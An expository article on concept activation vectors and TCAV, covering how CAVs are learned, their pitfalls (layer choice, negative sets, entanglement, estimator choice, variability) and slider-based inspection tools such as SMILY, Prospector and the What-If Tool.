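# Concept Activation Vectors and Slider Interfaces for Inspecting Classifiers

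## What the systems are and the ideas they rest on

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that stands for a concept a person has chosen, such as "striped". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced CAVs and TCAV (Testing with CAVs), a test that measures how a classifier's output responds to the concept. In 2019 another team at Google added sliders based on CAVs to an image search tool for pathologists. Both systems belong to a wider family of methods for inspecting a model, in which a person changes something that has a name and watches how the output changes. In other methods in this family, the person changes an ordinary input, such as a patient's glucose level. Related research puts sliders on numbers that a model has learned for itself, which have no names.

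### A zebra classifier

A network that scores a photograph as a zebra, a horse or a taxi is a discriminative model, meaning that it maps an input to a label or a score. A photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, gives the network 120,000 numbers, which are its input features. For a model that works on a table, the input features are the columns, such as age, hours worked per week and blood glucose.

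The network processes the numbers in layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it and computes new ones, called its activations. If a middle layer produces a 14 by 14 grid with 500 numbers at each position, the photograph has 98,000 activations in that layer. Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, these 98,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 98,000 dimensions. Ordinary geometry still works in this space, so one can measure the distance between two photographs' points, draw a boundary between two groups of points, or move a point in a chosen direction.

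Distance is useful because training tends to bring similar inputs close together. Photos of two zebras in different fields may share hardly any pixel values and still have nearby activations. Activations that serve as a compact description of an input are called an embedding. Directions can carry meaning too. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a well-known example from word embeddings, where the step from "queen" to "king" is roughly the same as the step from "woman" to "man", although gender was never named as a concept in training. A CAV is a direction of this kind, found by training a simple classifier on examples that a person has collected.

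The network's final output is a raw score for each class, called a logit. A fixed formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If the logits are 6 for zebra, 4 for horse and 1 for taxi, the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. A rise in the horse logit alone lowers the probability of zebra, so the logit is the cleaner measure of how one class responds to a change, and it is the measure TCAV uses.

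A gradient describes how a classifier's output responds to very small changes in its input. If $h_k(x)$ is the logit of class $k$ on the photograph $x$, the derivative $\partial h_k(x)/\partial x_{a,b}$ is the rate at which this logit changes as the pixel at position $(a,b)$ gets brighter. A derivative of 0.02 means that brightening the pixel by one small unit raises the logit by about 0.02. The gradient is the full list of these rates, one for each pixel. The rates hold only near the photograph $x$, since a large change can take the network into a region where they are different. TCAV uses gradients computed with respect to the activations of a middle layer instead of the pixels.

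In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) define a generative model as a mapping from a short list of numbers $z$ to a full instance $x$, such as an image, and contrast it with an embedding, which maps $x$ to $z$. A generative model of zebra pictures might take five numbers, called latent dimensions, and return a picture. Changing one of them might turn the animal's head, or it might alter the head, the background and the light all at once, because ordinary training doesn't specify what each number should control. Some models do both mappings. An autoencoder, for example, compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds the image from them.

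### Pixels and concepts

The zebra classifier computes on pixels and activations, while a person who asks why it labelled an image "zebra" thinks of stripes, hooves or savannah grass. Kim and colleagues describe this gap using two vector spaces. The axes of $E_m$ correspond to the model's data, meaning its input features and activations. The axes of $E_h$ correspond to human concepts, which nobody has fully listed. Interpreting a model then means finding a function from $E_m$ to $E_h$. They accept that this function may fail on some inputs and cannot cover every concept people have. They use only linear functions, which is why a single direction can represent a concept.

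The usual tool for inspecting image classifiers at the time was the saliency map, which marks each pixel by its importance for the output. Many of these maps are computed from the gradient just described. Kim and colleagues have two main complaints about them. First, each map explains only one photograph, so anyone who wants to know how the network treats zebras in general has to form an impression from many maps. They give the example of two cat pictures, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other, and ask how a viewer could tell from these how important ears are for the class "cat". Second, the viewer can't choose which concept to test. A bright patch on a zebra's flank could mean that the stripes mattered, or the colour, or the outline of the body. They also cite a finding by Julius Adebayo and others that networks with randomized parameters produce maps similar to those of the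 trained network, which casts doubt on how much the maps reveal about what a network has learned.

The first complaint applies only to global questions, which are about a whole class. A local explanation is appropriate for someone who wants to know which part of one X-ray led to its result. TCAV is for global questions and produces one number for each pair of concept and class.

For many models the gap is much narrower. A classifier that predicts income from census records already takes age, education and marital status as named inputs, so a person can change the age and see the new score directly. Tools for models of this kind appeared before TCAV. They treat the model as a black box, using only its inputs and outputs and not its internal layers.

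### The five systems

*Interacting with Predictions* (Krause, Perer and Ng, 2016) describes Prospector, the oldest of these systems. Krause, Perer and Ng built it at New York University and IBM Research to help data scientists understand predictive models. They studied its use by a team that was improving models for detecting the onset of diabetes from medical records. The user picks a patient, drags a marker along a bar for any feature, and sees the predicted risk change at once. Prospector also plots how the model's average prediction over the whole dataset depends on one feature.

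TCAV followed from Google, first as a preprint and then, in 2018, at the International Conference on Machine Learning. It is intended for analysts with little or no expertise in machine learning who want to know whether a concept matters to a network's prediction of a class. The analyst supplies pictures of the concept, and TCAV returns a score between 0 and 1 without retraining the network. Collecting pictures of stripes, for example, takes no expertise, but someone still needs access to the network's activations and gradients, which a person who uses the model only through a company's website does not have.

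Google released the What-If Tool in September 2018 as part of TensorBoard, a web application for people who develop models. The launch announcement, Google AI's *The What-If Tool* (2018), presented it as a way to analyse a model without writing code. Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, who describe the design in *The What-If Tool* (2019), first hoped to reach data journalists, activists and civil society groups as well. After trying it with a variety of people, they narrowed the audience to those with some experience of machine learning, such as computer science students, data scientists and product managers, because every user has to supply a trained model and a dataset.

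SMILY, short for "Similar Medical Images Like Yours", is a prototype that Cai and colleagues built at Google for pathologists, who examine tissue under the microscope, often to diagnose cancer. A pathologist submits an image of tissue, and SMILY retrieves the most similar images from past patients along with their diagnoses, but does not propose a diagnosis itself. The similarities that matter to a doctor vary from case to case, so the pathologist can redirect the search by cropping the image, marking good results, or moving sliders, each based on a CAV and named after a clinical concept such as "Fused Glands".

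Unlike the other four systems, interactive reconstruction, which Ross and colleagues developed at Harvard, is a task for measuring whether people can understand a generative model. It is intended for researchers who want to compare such models. A participant sees a target image beside one the model has generated, and moves controls for the latent dimensions until the two nearly match. The researchers record how often participants succeed and how long they take.

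Several people worked on more than one of the Google systems. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas co-wrote all three papers, Been Kim and Carrie Cai worked on both TCAV and SMILY, and James Wexler worked on TCAV before he led the What-If Tool paper. This overlap helps to explain why later writers tend to mention the three systems together, and how a sentence that covers all three can mislead.

In their survey of earlier work, Ross and colleagues list Prospector, the What-If Tool and SMILY as related approaches for discriminative models, ending the sentence with "who use sliders to display exemplars matching user-defined concept activation vectors". That clause is true only of SMILY, though a reader could easily apply it to all three systems. An exemplar is an instance that a person looks at to understand what a feature or concept means.

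Prospector has sliders that set input features, and the screen shows how the prediction changes. Krause, Perer and Bertini (2016), in *Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models*, describe a user who drags them to specify a "fictional" patient. The What-If Tool relies mostly on editable fields and plots. The user types a new value and presses a button to run the model again. Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, a tutorial from the group behind the tool, mentions a slider, but it sets the classification threshold, the score above which a person counts as "high income". For comparison, the What-If Tool can also display the most similar real record that the model classifies differently. It finds that record by comparing feature values, without using a CAV.

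Kim and colleagues sorted pictures by their similarity to a CAV to check that the direction matched the concept. This comes close to displaying exemplars, but TCAV has no slider. SMILY turned that kind of matching into a control that a doctor can move.

### Two senses of "predefined"

The same sentence in Ross and colleagues describes the three systems as working with "predefined meaningful features". In each system, a person decides what a control means before anyone uses it, but "predefined" covers two quite different situations.

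In Prospector and the What-If Tool, a predefined feature is normally a column in a table. Whoever assembled the data decided what "age" means, and the model received the column as an input. When a user changes an age from 42 to 48, only that input changes, and the new score is the model's actual output for the altered record, not an estimate. A column can still mean less than its name suggests. Krause and colleagues show a glucose column in which many entries were averages that stood in for missing tests. A larger restriction is that users can ask only about columns that exist. A lender who wonders whether a model favours cautious applicants has nothing to edit if no column records caution.

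With a CAV, a person chooses the concept after training has finished. The zebra classifier never received a number for "striped", and perhaps none of its labels mentioned stripes. The analyst gathers striped pictures and finds the direction from the network's activations. This gives the analyst much more freedom in choosing concepts. Kim and colleagues used CAVs to examine two widely used image classifiers for concepts of colour, texture, gender and race, none of which was among the classes the networks had learned. For some concepts, they found that 30 pictures from a search engine were enough to find the direction.

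With a CAV, the link between the concept's name and the direction is an estimate. If most of the striped pictures happen to show shirts, the direction may stand partly for cloth, but the label "striped" will look just as trustworthy. The TCAV and SMILY studies therefore check whether a CAV captures the intended concept. The What-If Tool has no such check and little need for one, because a field such as age cannot be mislabeled in this way.

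The latent dimensions in interactive reconstruction are not predefined in either sense. For one set of models, trained on handwritten digits, Ross and colleagues put an empty text box next to each control so that participants could name it if they worked out what it did.

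## Learning a concept direction from examples

To find a direction for "striped" in the zebra classifier, an analyst needs two sets of pictures, a layer to read and a simple classifier. Kim and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Choose examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects. They need not come from the network's training data.
2. Choose a negative set, usually random photographs.
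3. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer $l$. The point for a picture $x$ is $f_l(x)$.
4. Fit a linear classifier to the two groups of points. This means finding a list of weights $v$, one per activation, and an offset $b$, so that $v \cdot f_l(x) + b$ is above zero for the concept examples and below zero for the rest. The dot stands for multiplying each weight by its activation and adding up the products.
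5. Keep $v$, scaled to length one. The boundary between the groups is the flat surface on which the sum equals zero, and $v$ is its normal, the vector at right angles to it, pointing to the concept side. This vector is the CAV.

Suppose a layer had two activations and the fit gave $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and $b = -2$. A picture with activations $(3, 1)$ scores 1.0 and falls on the striped side, while one with activations $(1, 1)$ scores −0.6 and falls on the non-striped side. Moving either picture one unit along $v$ raises its score by exactly 1, more than a step of the same length in any other direction. The CAV therefore gives the direction of the shortest path from "not striped" to "striped", as the linear classifier separates them.

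Real groups of points overlap, and *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that these classifiers are usually 80 to 95% accurate. Accuracy is only informative when measured on pictures left out of the fit, because with 30 pictures in each set and 98,000 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always split the two sets perfectly, whatever they show. For the same reason, even a randomly chosen set of pictures yields a CAV, as Kim and colleagues warn. To guard against this, they train the CAV many times against different random sets and test whether the TCAV scores agree.

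### The choice of layer

Kim and colleagues measured the accuracy of their linear classifiers at each layer, using a test set one third the size of the training set. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while accuracy for objects and people rose towards the output. This fits older evidence that early layers detect edges and simple patterns, which later layers combine. Nicolson and colleagues therefore worked near the end of the network, and in their main experiments they kept only CAVs with at least 90% test accuracy. They skipped any layer followed only by a weighted sum of its activations, because the gradient there is the same for every picture, which leaves nothing to compare across pictures.

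A concept can be easy to separate at several layers without having one direction that they share. Let $f$ be the part of the network between an earlier and a later layer. Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV $u$ in the first and a CAV $v$ in the second consistent if

$$f(a + u) = f(a) + v$$

for the activations $a$ of every input. In words, a step along $u$ must have the same effect further on as a step along $v$. A common operation called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is enough to break this. Take a step of +1 just before a ReLU. An activation of 2 becomes 3, and the output rises by 1. An activation of −3 becomes −2, and the output stays at 0. The matching step after the ReLU differs from picture to picture, so no single $v$ fits them all. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors exist only if $f$ is a linear function plus a part that repeats itself with exactly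 $u$ as its period, which they think unlikely in a trained network.

Nicolson and colleagues also measured the mismatch between layers in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, for the concept "striped". They searched for the best match in the later layer by gradient descent, adjusting $v$ in small steps to shrink the error, but the error did not reach zero. Ordinary CAVs had a larger error than this optimum but a smaller error than CAVs from random pictures. The directions at the two layers are related, and Nicolson and colleagues suspect that these directions capture different components of the same concept.

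An analyst who reads only one layer can therefore reach the wrong conclusion. The TCAV score is the share of a class's pictures for which a small step along the CAV raises the class's logit. By this measure, stripes favoured "tiger" and "leopard" at one late layer of the same ResNet-50 but had no effect at earlier layers, although the linear classifiers separated stripes with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. Nicolson and colleagues computed an agreement measure that equals 1 when all layers agree and 0 when they split evenly. Its mean was 0.868 for 16 concepts and 6 classes in ResNet-50, but 14% of the values were 0.5 or lower. In a smaller network that they trained on synthetic images, the mean was 0.841 and 23% of the values were that low. Layers usually agree, but not often enough to rely on just one, and Nicolson and colleagues recommend making CAVs at several.

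### The negative set and relative CAVs

When the negative set is random photographs, a CAV captures whatever distinguishes the concept examples from pictures in general, which is often more than the analyst intended. For example, pictures of brown hair and pictures of black hair both differ from random pictures by containing hair, so their CAVs point in similar directions.

Kim and colleagues deal with this by training the classifier on two concepts at once. For concepts $C$ and $D$, the activations of $C$'s examples form the positive set and those of $D$'s examples form the negative set. The normal to the boundary, $v_{C,D}$, is a relative CAV, and a picture's position along it shows whether the picture is closer to $C$ or to $D$. The negative set can also combine several concepts. For stripes, Kim and colleagues pooled dotted and meshed textures. They used relative CAVs in many of their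 experiments. A relative CAV has a narrower meaning, because a CAV fitted to separate stripes from dots and meshes was not fitted to separate striped surfaces from plain ones.

Some pathologists using SMILY expected that moving the "Fused Glands" slider backwards would return tissue with unfused glands, and were surprised to get tissue with no glands. This result makes sense for a CAV trained against a random negative set, since tissue without glands is also far from tissue with fused ones. Cai and colleagues therefore adopted relative CAVs, retraining them with an opposing concept as the negative set. They suggest that designers of such sliders ask users whether the low end should mean the absence of the concept or its opposite.

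Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and made CAVs for clinical signs that experts had labelled in a separate set of skin images, using 70 images per concept. With random images as the negative set, the linear classifiers reached only 50 to 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75% with images that the experts had marked as lacking the sign.

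But the second group of CAVs had a fault that showed in their cosine similarities. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The CAV for regular vascular structures had a similarity of zero or less with every other CAV except the one for irregular vascular structures, its opposite, where the similarity was 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the shared negative set. Both classifiers had to separate their examples from the same images, which contained no vascular structures, so both learned partly to detect whether such structures were present. The pattern disappeared with random negatives.

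Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither group of CAVs could support meaningful TCAV scores. An analyst who saw only the scores would have had no reason to doubt them, because they mostly agreed across layers and irregular signs favoured a diagnosis of melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

### Checking what a CAV stands for

Held-out accuracy measures how well a direction separates new examples of the concept from other pictures, but it does not identify the feature that separates them. Kim and colleagues therefore added two visual checks. In one, they ranked pictures not used to train the CAV by the cosine similarity between their activations and the CAV. When they ranked pictures of stripes along a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which may relate to the suits and ties that a CEO wears. When they ranked pictures of neckties along a CAV for "model women", the top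 three all showed women wearing them.

These rankings suggest that the vectors capture something of the intended concept, but they also reveal unintended features learned from the example pictures. A direction learned from photographs of CEOs that ranks pinstripes first presumably also represents business clothing. Kim and colleagues propose using the sorting to reveal biases in the pictures from which an analyst learned a CAV.

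The second check generates an image by starting with a random one and gradually changing its pixels so that the activations move further in the direction of the CAV. Kim and colleagues did this for knitted texture, corgis and Siberian huskies, and judged that the patterns reflected the concepts. The weakness of both checks is that the viewer already knows the concept's name and can easily find what it suggests.

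Cai and colleagues tested whether a pathologist could recognize concepts without being told their names. They showed the pathologist the images that each of four CAVs retrieved and asked which concepts the CAVs captured. The pathologist identified most of them and mentioned no extra concepts, except for "Fused Glands", where the pathologist also named three others. The test was small, with one pathologist and four concepts, but it was stricter than one in which the viewer already knows which concept to look for.

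### Concepts that travel together

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV entangled when it also captures a second concept, such as the cloth in pictures of striped shirts. To study this, they built *Elements*, a synthetic dataset in which each image holds four objects and the researcher decides which combinations of shape, colour and texture can occur. They trained networks on three versions. In the first, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

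The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity in the first network and a small positive similarity in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept trained on different random sets. This was unavoidable because nothing in the third network's training data required it to distinguish the two concepts.

The second version is closer to real data, where features tend to occur together but can also occur apart. The TCAV score for "red" was high for the class of striped triangles, although colour is not part of the class definition. The network recognised striped triangles in all 2,374 of the 5,000 test images that contained them. Nicolson and colleagues infer from this that the network was unlikely to rely on red, and that the high score came from the overlap between the two CAVs. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since a network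 could give redness some weight and still make no mistakes.

Concepts that exclude each other also become linked. Each object in *Elements* has only one colour, and the CAVs for different colours often had negative similarities, so moving towards red also meant moving away from blue and green. Nicolson and colleagues suggest plotting the similarities between all the CAVs in a study to check whether the concepts are linked in the ways the analyst expects.

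A CAV can also unintentionally encode where the concept appears in the example images. In a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, a layer's activations form a grid that roughly matches the layout of the picture, with a list of numbers at each position. Nicolson and colleagues arranged the entries of a CAV back into this grid and computed the length of the part at each position. A longer part means the CAV depends more on that region. When all the striped examples had their stripes on the left, the CAV was close to zero on the right, so it represented "stripes on the left" even if it was labelled "striped".

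Analysts can use separate CAVs for the same concept in different parts of an image to test whether a network's response to it depends on location. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with a class for striped triangles on the left of the image, then tested it with separate CAVs for stripes on the left and on the right. The left-hand CAV had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand CAV's score often did not differ from those of random CAVs, so the network evidently treated stripes differently depending on where they appeared.

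The map showed that the melanoma classifier's CAV for "dark borders", the blacked-out areas around some photographs, responded mainly to the top edge, although its name implies the whole border. Flipping the example images at random improved the linear classifier's accuracy but barely evened out the map, which suggests that the network itself represents the borders unevenly. A ruler in the photograph, another possible distraction, counted towards a diagnosis of melanoma according to the CAV from one layer and against it according to the CAV from another. The two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust either more.

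### Separation and signal

Even with better examples, a linear classifier learns the direction that best separates the two groups, which can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

Suppose that adding stripes to a picture raises the first of two activations by 2 and leaves the second alone. The concept's own direction is then $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that brightness, which has nothing to do with stripes, moves both activations up and down together, so that each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. A high first activation could now mean stripes or just a bright picture. The second activation reflects brightness, so subtracting part of it makes the classification more reliable. For bell-shaped groups with the same spread, the best boundary has the normal

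$$v \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{+} - \mu_{-}),$$

where $\mu_{+}$ and $\mu_{-}$ are the average activations of the two groups and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of variances and covariances. With these numbers, the normal points along $(1, -0.8)$, about 39 degrees away from the concept's direction. If a class's logit depends only on the second activation, adding stripes does not affect it at all, yet the CAV indicates that stripes lower it.

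Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem in *Navigating Neural Space*, drawing on earlier work about linear models in brain imaging. Their remedy is a pattern-based CAV, which comes from predicting each activation from the concept label, rather than predicting the label from the activations as an ordinary CAV does. When the label is yes or no, the pattern-based CAV is the average activations of the concept examples minus those of the other examples. In the example above, this difference of means is $(2, 0)$, which is the right direction.

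To test the idea on real networks, Pahde and colleagues created pairs of images identical except for the concept and used the difference between their activations as the true direction. The concepts were timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and body parts of computer-drawn birds. For all three datasets, and in all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the pattern-based CAV had a higher cosine similarity with the true direction than the normal of a support vector machine (SVM), the most common classifier for making CAVs. The SVM was better at telling images with the concept from images without it, as it is designed to do. Rescaling the activations before the fit made the difference in similarity smaller but did not eliminate it, and Pahde and colleagues note that analysts often skip this step.

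The bird pictures also provided a test of TCAV scores. One body part defined each class and the others varied at random, so an accurate network had to use that part. A faithful TCAV score should therefore be far from the neutral value of 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible in every class, while CAVs from ordinary linear classifiers did not. In a third network, ResNet18, every method reached the maximum distance.

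Pahde and colleagues then used the CAVs to repair networks that had learned to treat a timestamp as a sign of melanoma. They trained each network further with a penalty on its sensitivity along the CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that a separate attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.55 with the SVM's CAV and to 0.26 with the pattern-based one. In ResNet18, that share barely changed with either CAV. The pattern-based CAV raised ResNet18's accuracy on images that all carried a timestamp from 0.54 to 0.73, but lowered its accuracy on clean images from 0.84 to 0.76. With the SVM's CAV, accuracy on the timestamped images rose only to 0.59.

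The best estimator therefore depends on the purpose. Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means for measuring or changing a network's response to a concept, and an ordinary classifier for deciding whether the concept is present in a picture. Neither method prevents entanglement. For example, a difference of means computed from striped shirts still includes cloth as well as stripes. They leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

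### How many examples, and how stable the result

Collecting concept examples is the laborious part, but small sets can work. Kim and colleagues used sets of 30 pictures from a search engine to study the class "dumbbell" and found that the concept "arms" mattered more than the others they tried. This agreed with an earlier observation that a network's generated image of a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

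Cai and colleagues measured how the number of labeled examples affects a CAV. Two pathologists marked which clinical concepts were visible in 100 tissue images, and the team compared CAVs from fewer labels with the CAV from all of them. With 20 labels, the cosine similarity was about 0.9, an angle of roughly 26 degrees. This is close agreement, because two unrelated directions in SMILY's 128-dimensional embedding would typically have a similarity within about 0.1 of zero. The comparison shows that the CAV is stable, but not that it captures the intended concept. If all 100 images shared a misleading feature, the CAV from 20 labels would match the full one just as well.

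The random examples are cheaper, but they bring in chance. Two analysts with the same striped pictures and different random photographs get different CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, give the case of a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next, which turns a positive effect into none. They worked out how fast this variation shrinks. Let $\beta_N$ be the CAV from a logistic regression, another common linear classifier, with a fixed set of concept examples and $N$ random ones. Under mild conditions it settles towards a limit $\beta_\infty$, with

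$$\sqrt{N}\,(\beta_N - \beta_\infty) \to \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma),$$

a bell-shaped distribution around zero, where $\Sigma$ here describes the spread of the estimates. It follows that the variance falls in proportion to $1/N$. Doubling the number of random examples halves the variance, and halving the typical error takes four times as many.

Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments followed this rule closely. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300, computed 50 CAVs at each size, and repeated the procedure ten times, using models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. Support vector machines and the difference of means behaved the same way. On tabular data, the difference of means gave the most stable CAVs for a given amount of computation. They also cite other researchers' measurement that this method is about 46 times faster on average.

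TCAV scores did not follow the rule, because their variance fell at first and then often levelled off, however many random examples went into each CAV. The score depends only on whether a step along the CAV raises or lowers the logit. For some pictures the effect is almost zero, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip its sign. Averaging over several independent runs reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting as many random examples as possible into one fit to get a stable direction, for instance to steer a model. To get a stable score, they recommend dividing the same examples among several fits and averaging the results.

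The theorem applies to a fixed set of concept examples. Adding random photographs therefore brings a CAV closer to the limit for one set of striped pictures, but a second set may have a different limit. Wenkmann and Garreau cite a study by Vikram Ramaswamy and others in which CAVs for the same concept from different datasets sometimes had low cosine similarity. An analyst with a fixed budget may learn more from a second, independently collected set of concept pictures than from another thousand random photographs.

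Wenkmann and Garreau also found that different estimators produced very similar CAVs, whereas Pahde and colleagues report large differences. Both findings could be correct. Linear classifiers usually penalize large weights, and a stronger penalty brings the classifier's normal closer to the difference of means. The scale of the activations also affects how close they are. Only Pahde and colleagues compared CAVs with a known direction, which is a stronger test than comparing estimators with each other.

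### Regions and words in place of directions

All these estimators assume that a flat boundary can isolate the concept. Suppose a layer places striped animals in one cluster, striped fabrics in another and plain surfaces in between. No single direction then leads from plain to striped. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) instead use a kernel support vector machine, which can draw curved boundaries, and represent the concept by the region that the boundary encloses. On several datasets, they found that regions matched the distribution of concept examples better than single directions did, and that the resulting explanations of whole classes agreed more closely with human annotations.

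Regions take longer to compute than ordinary CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computing time for regions grew with the square of the number of random examples, while for ordinary CAVs it grew in direct proportion. A curved boundary also has a different normal at each point, so a region has no single vector for SMILY to add to a query when a pathologist moves a slider.

Other methods still represent a concept as a direction but let a person specify it in words. They use vision-language models such as CLIP, which place pictures and phrases in one shared space, so that a photograph of stripes lies near the word "striped". *TextCAVs* (2024) uses a linear layer to link the activations of the network under study to CLIP's space. This link turns a typed description into a CAV, so the analyst doesn't need to collect pictures for each concept. *LG-CAV* (2024) also uses a vision-language model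 to guide the training of a CAV. Testing a new concept then takes little more than typing its name, but the meaning of the CAV depends on a second model. If CLIP associates "CEO" with men in suits, the CAV will probably inherit that association, and the analyst has no example pictures that might reveal it.

### Single neurons

A CAV normally combines the activations of many neurons, the units that each produce one activation. A person could skip the training and pick out a single neuron if it stood for a recognisable concept, but for years most researchers thought neurons mixed unrelated concepts too much for this to work. One well-known neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) reports that the activations of related pictures were much more similar to a learned concept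 vector than to the direction of a single neuron.

Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computation can be described with as few active neurons as active features from sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to split activations into separate features. In October 2026, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued that researchers had misread the original evidence against neurons. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, one of the two networks that Kim and colleagues examined with CAVs. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in the Anthropic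 study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what each neuron in a language model contributes to the output and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

These results weaken one argument for learned directions, that single neurons are unreadable. But a concept that a person chooses may still not have its own neuron. A pathologist's idea of fused glands may correspond to no neuron in a general image network, or to dozens, and Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Examples also still help with detection. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same researchers found that neurons selected to detect harmful text usually did so less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though the neurons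 steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

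## Computing how sensitive a classifier is to a concept

A network can represent stripes without using them to recognise zebras. A CAV for "striped" shows only that one layer's activations separate striped pictures from others. TCAV also measures how a class's logit changes when a picture's activations move a tiny distance along the CAV.

### Conceptual sensitivity and the TCAV score

Let $h_{l,k}$ be the part of the network after layer $l$, which turns that layer's activations into the logit of class $k$. Kim and colleagues define the conceptual sensitivity of class $k$ to concept $C$ on a picture $x$ as

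$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v,$$

where $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length one. A step of length $\epsilon$ along the CAV changes activation $a_i$ by $\epsilon v_i$, and this changes the logit by about $\epsilon v_i \, \partial h_{l,k}/\partial a_i$. Adding up these changes and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the dot product on the right. The gradient does not depend on the concept, so once an analyst has computed it for a picture, each further concept costs only one more dot product.

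Suppose a layer has two activations, read at a point where they can be negative, and the zebra logit is $h = 2a_1 - a_2 + a_1 a_2$. Because of the product, the effect of each activation depends on the other. The gradient is $(2 + a_2,\; -1 + a_1)$, and with the CAV $(0.6, 0.8)$ the sensitivity is

$$S = 0.6(2 + a_2) + 0.8(-1 + a_1) = 0.4 + 0.8a_1 + 0.6a_2.$$

Five zebra pictures with different activations give five different results:

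| Activations | Gradient | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 0) | 1.8 |
| (0, 0) | (2, −1) | 0.4 |
| (−1, 0) | (2, −2) | −0.4 |
| (0, −1) | (1, −1) | −0.2 |
| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

The TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which the sensitivity is positive. If class $k$ has $n$ inputs and $n_{+}$ of them have a positive sensitivity, then

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n_{+}}{n}.$$

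In the example, three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 3/5. This does not mean that stripes account for 60% of the zebra logit, or that 60% of the zebras look striped. It also does not show whether stripes would make the network more likely to label a horse "zebra", because the score is computed only from pictures of zebras.

### How the layer limits the score

Without the product term, the logit would be $2a_1 - a_2$. Its gradient is $(2, -1)$ everywhere, so all five pictures would have a sensitivity of 0.4 and the score would be 1. In general, if the logit is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, the gradient is the list of weights, so the sensitivity is the same for every input and the score can only be 0 or 1.

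This happens at the last hidden layer of many classifiers. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, excluded that layer from one of their CAV experiments for this reason. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) includes such layers in two networks, and every run there gives a score of 0 or 1. Averaging 20 runs produces fractions again, but an average of 0.85 at such a layer means that 17 of the 20 CAVs had a positive sensitivity, not that the concept raised the logit for 85% of the pictures.

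Software can depart from this definition. *Gradient of activation arrays*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, quotes a function from Kim's code with a comment that its gradient points towards a lower probability of the class, so the function counts negative dot products as evidence for the concept. A class's probability also depends on the other classes' logits, so with three or more classes the sign of the probability's gradient along a CAV can vary between pictures, even at the last hidden layer. Two programs that report a "TCAV score" may therefore give different scores at that layer.

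Scores from different layers often agree, but not always, and two recent papers try to reduce an analyst's dependence on the choice. *E-TCAV* (2026) proposes the penultimate layer as a stand-in for the others. To measure how well one layer represents another, it uses

$$\bar{A}(l, l_p) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \left(1 - |\mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l} - \mathrm{TCAV}_{c,l_p}|\right),$$

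where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of concepts. The formula comes from asking whether both layers' scores fall on the same side of a threshold, and averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The layers disagree only at thresholds between their two scores. Because the measure gives no special place to 0.5, scores of 0.45 and 0.55 have an agreement of 0.9 although they point to opposite effects, while scores of 0.6 and 1.0 have an agreement of only 0.6 although both are positive.

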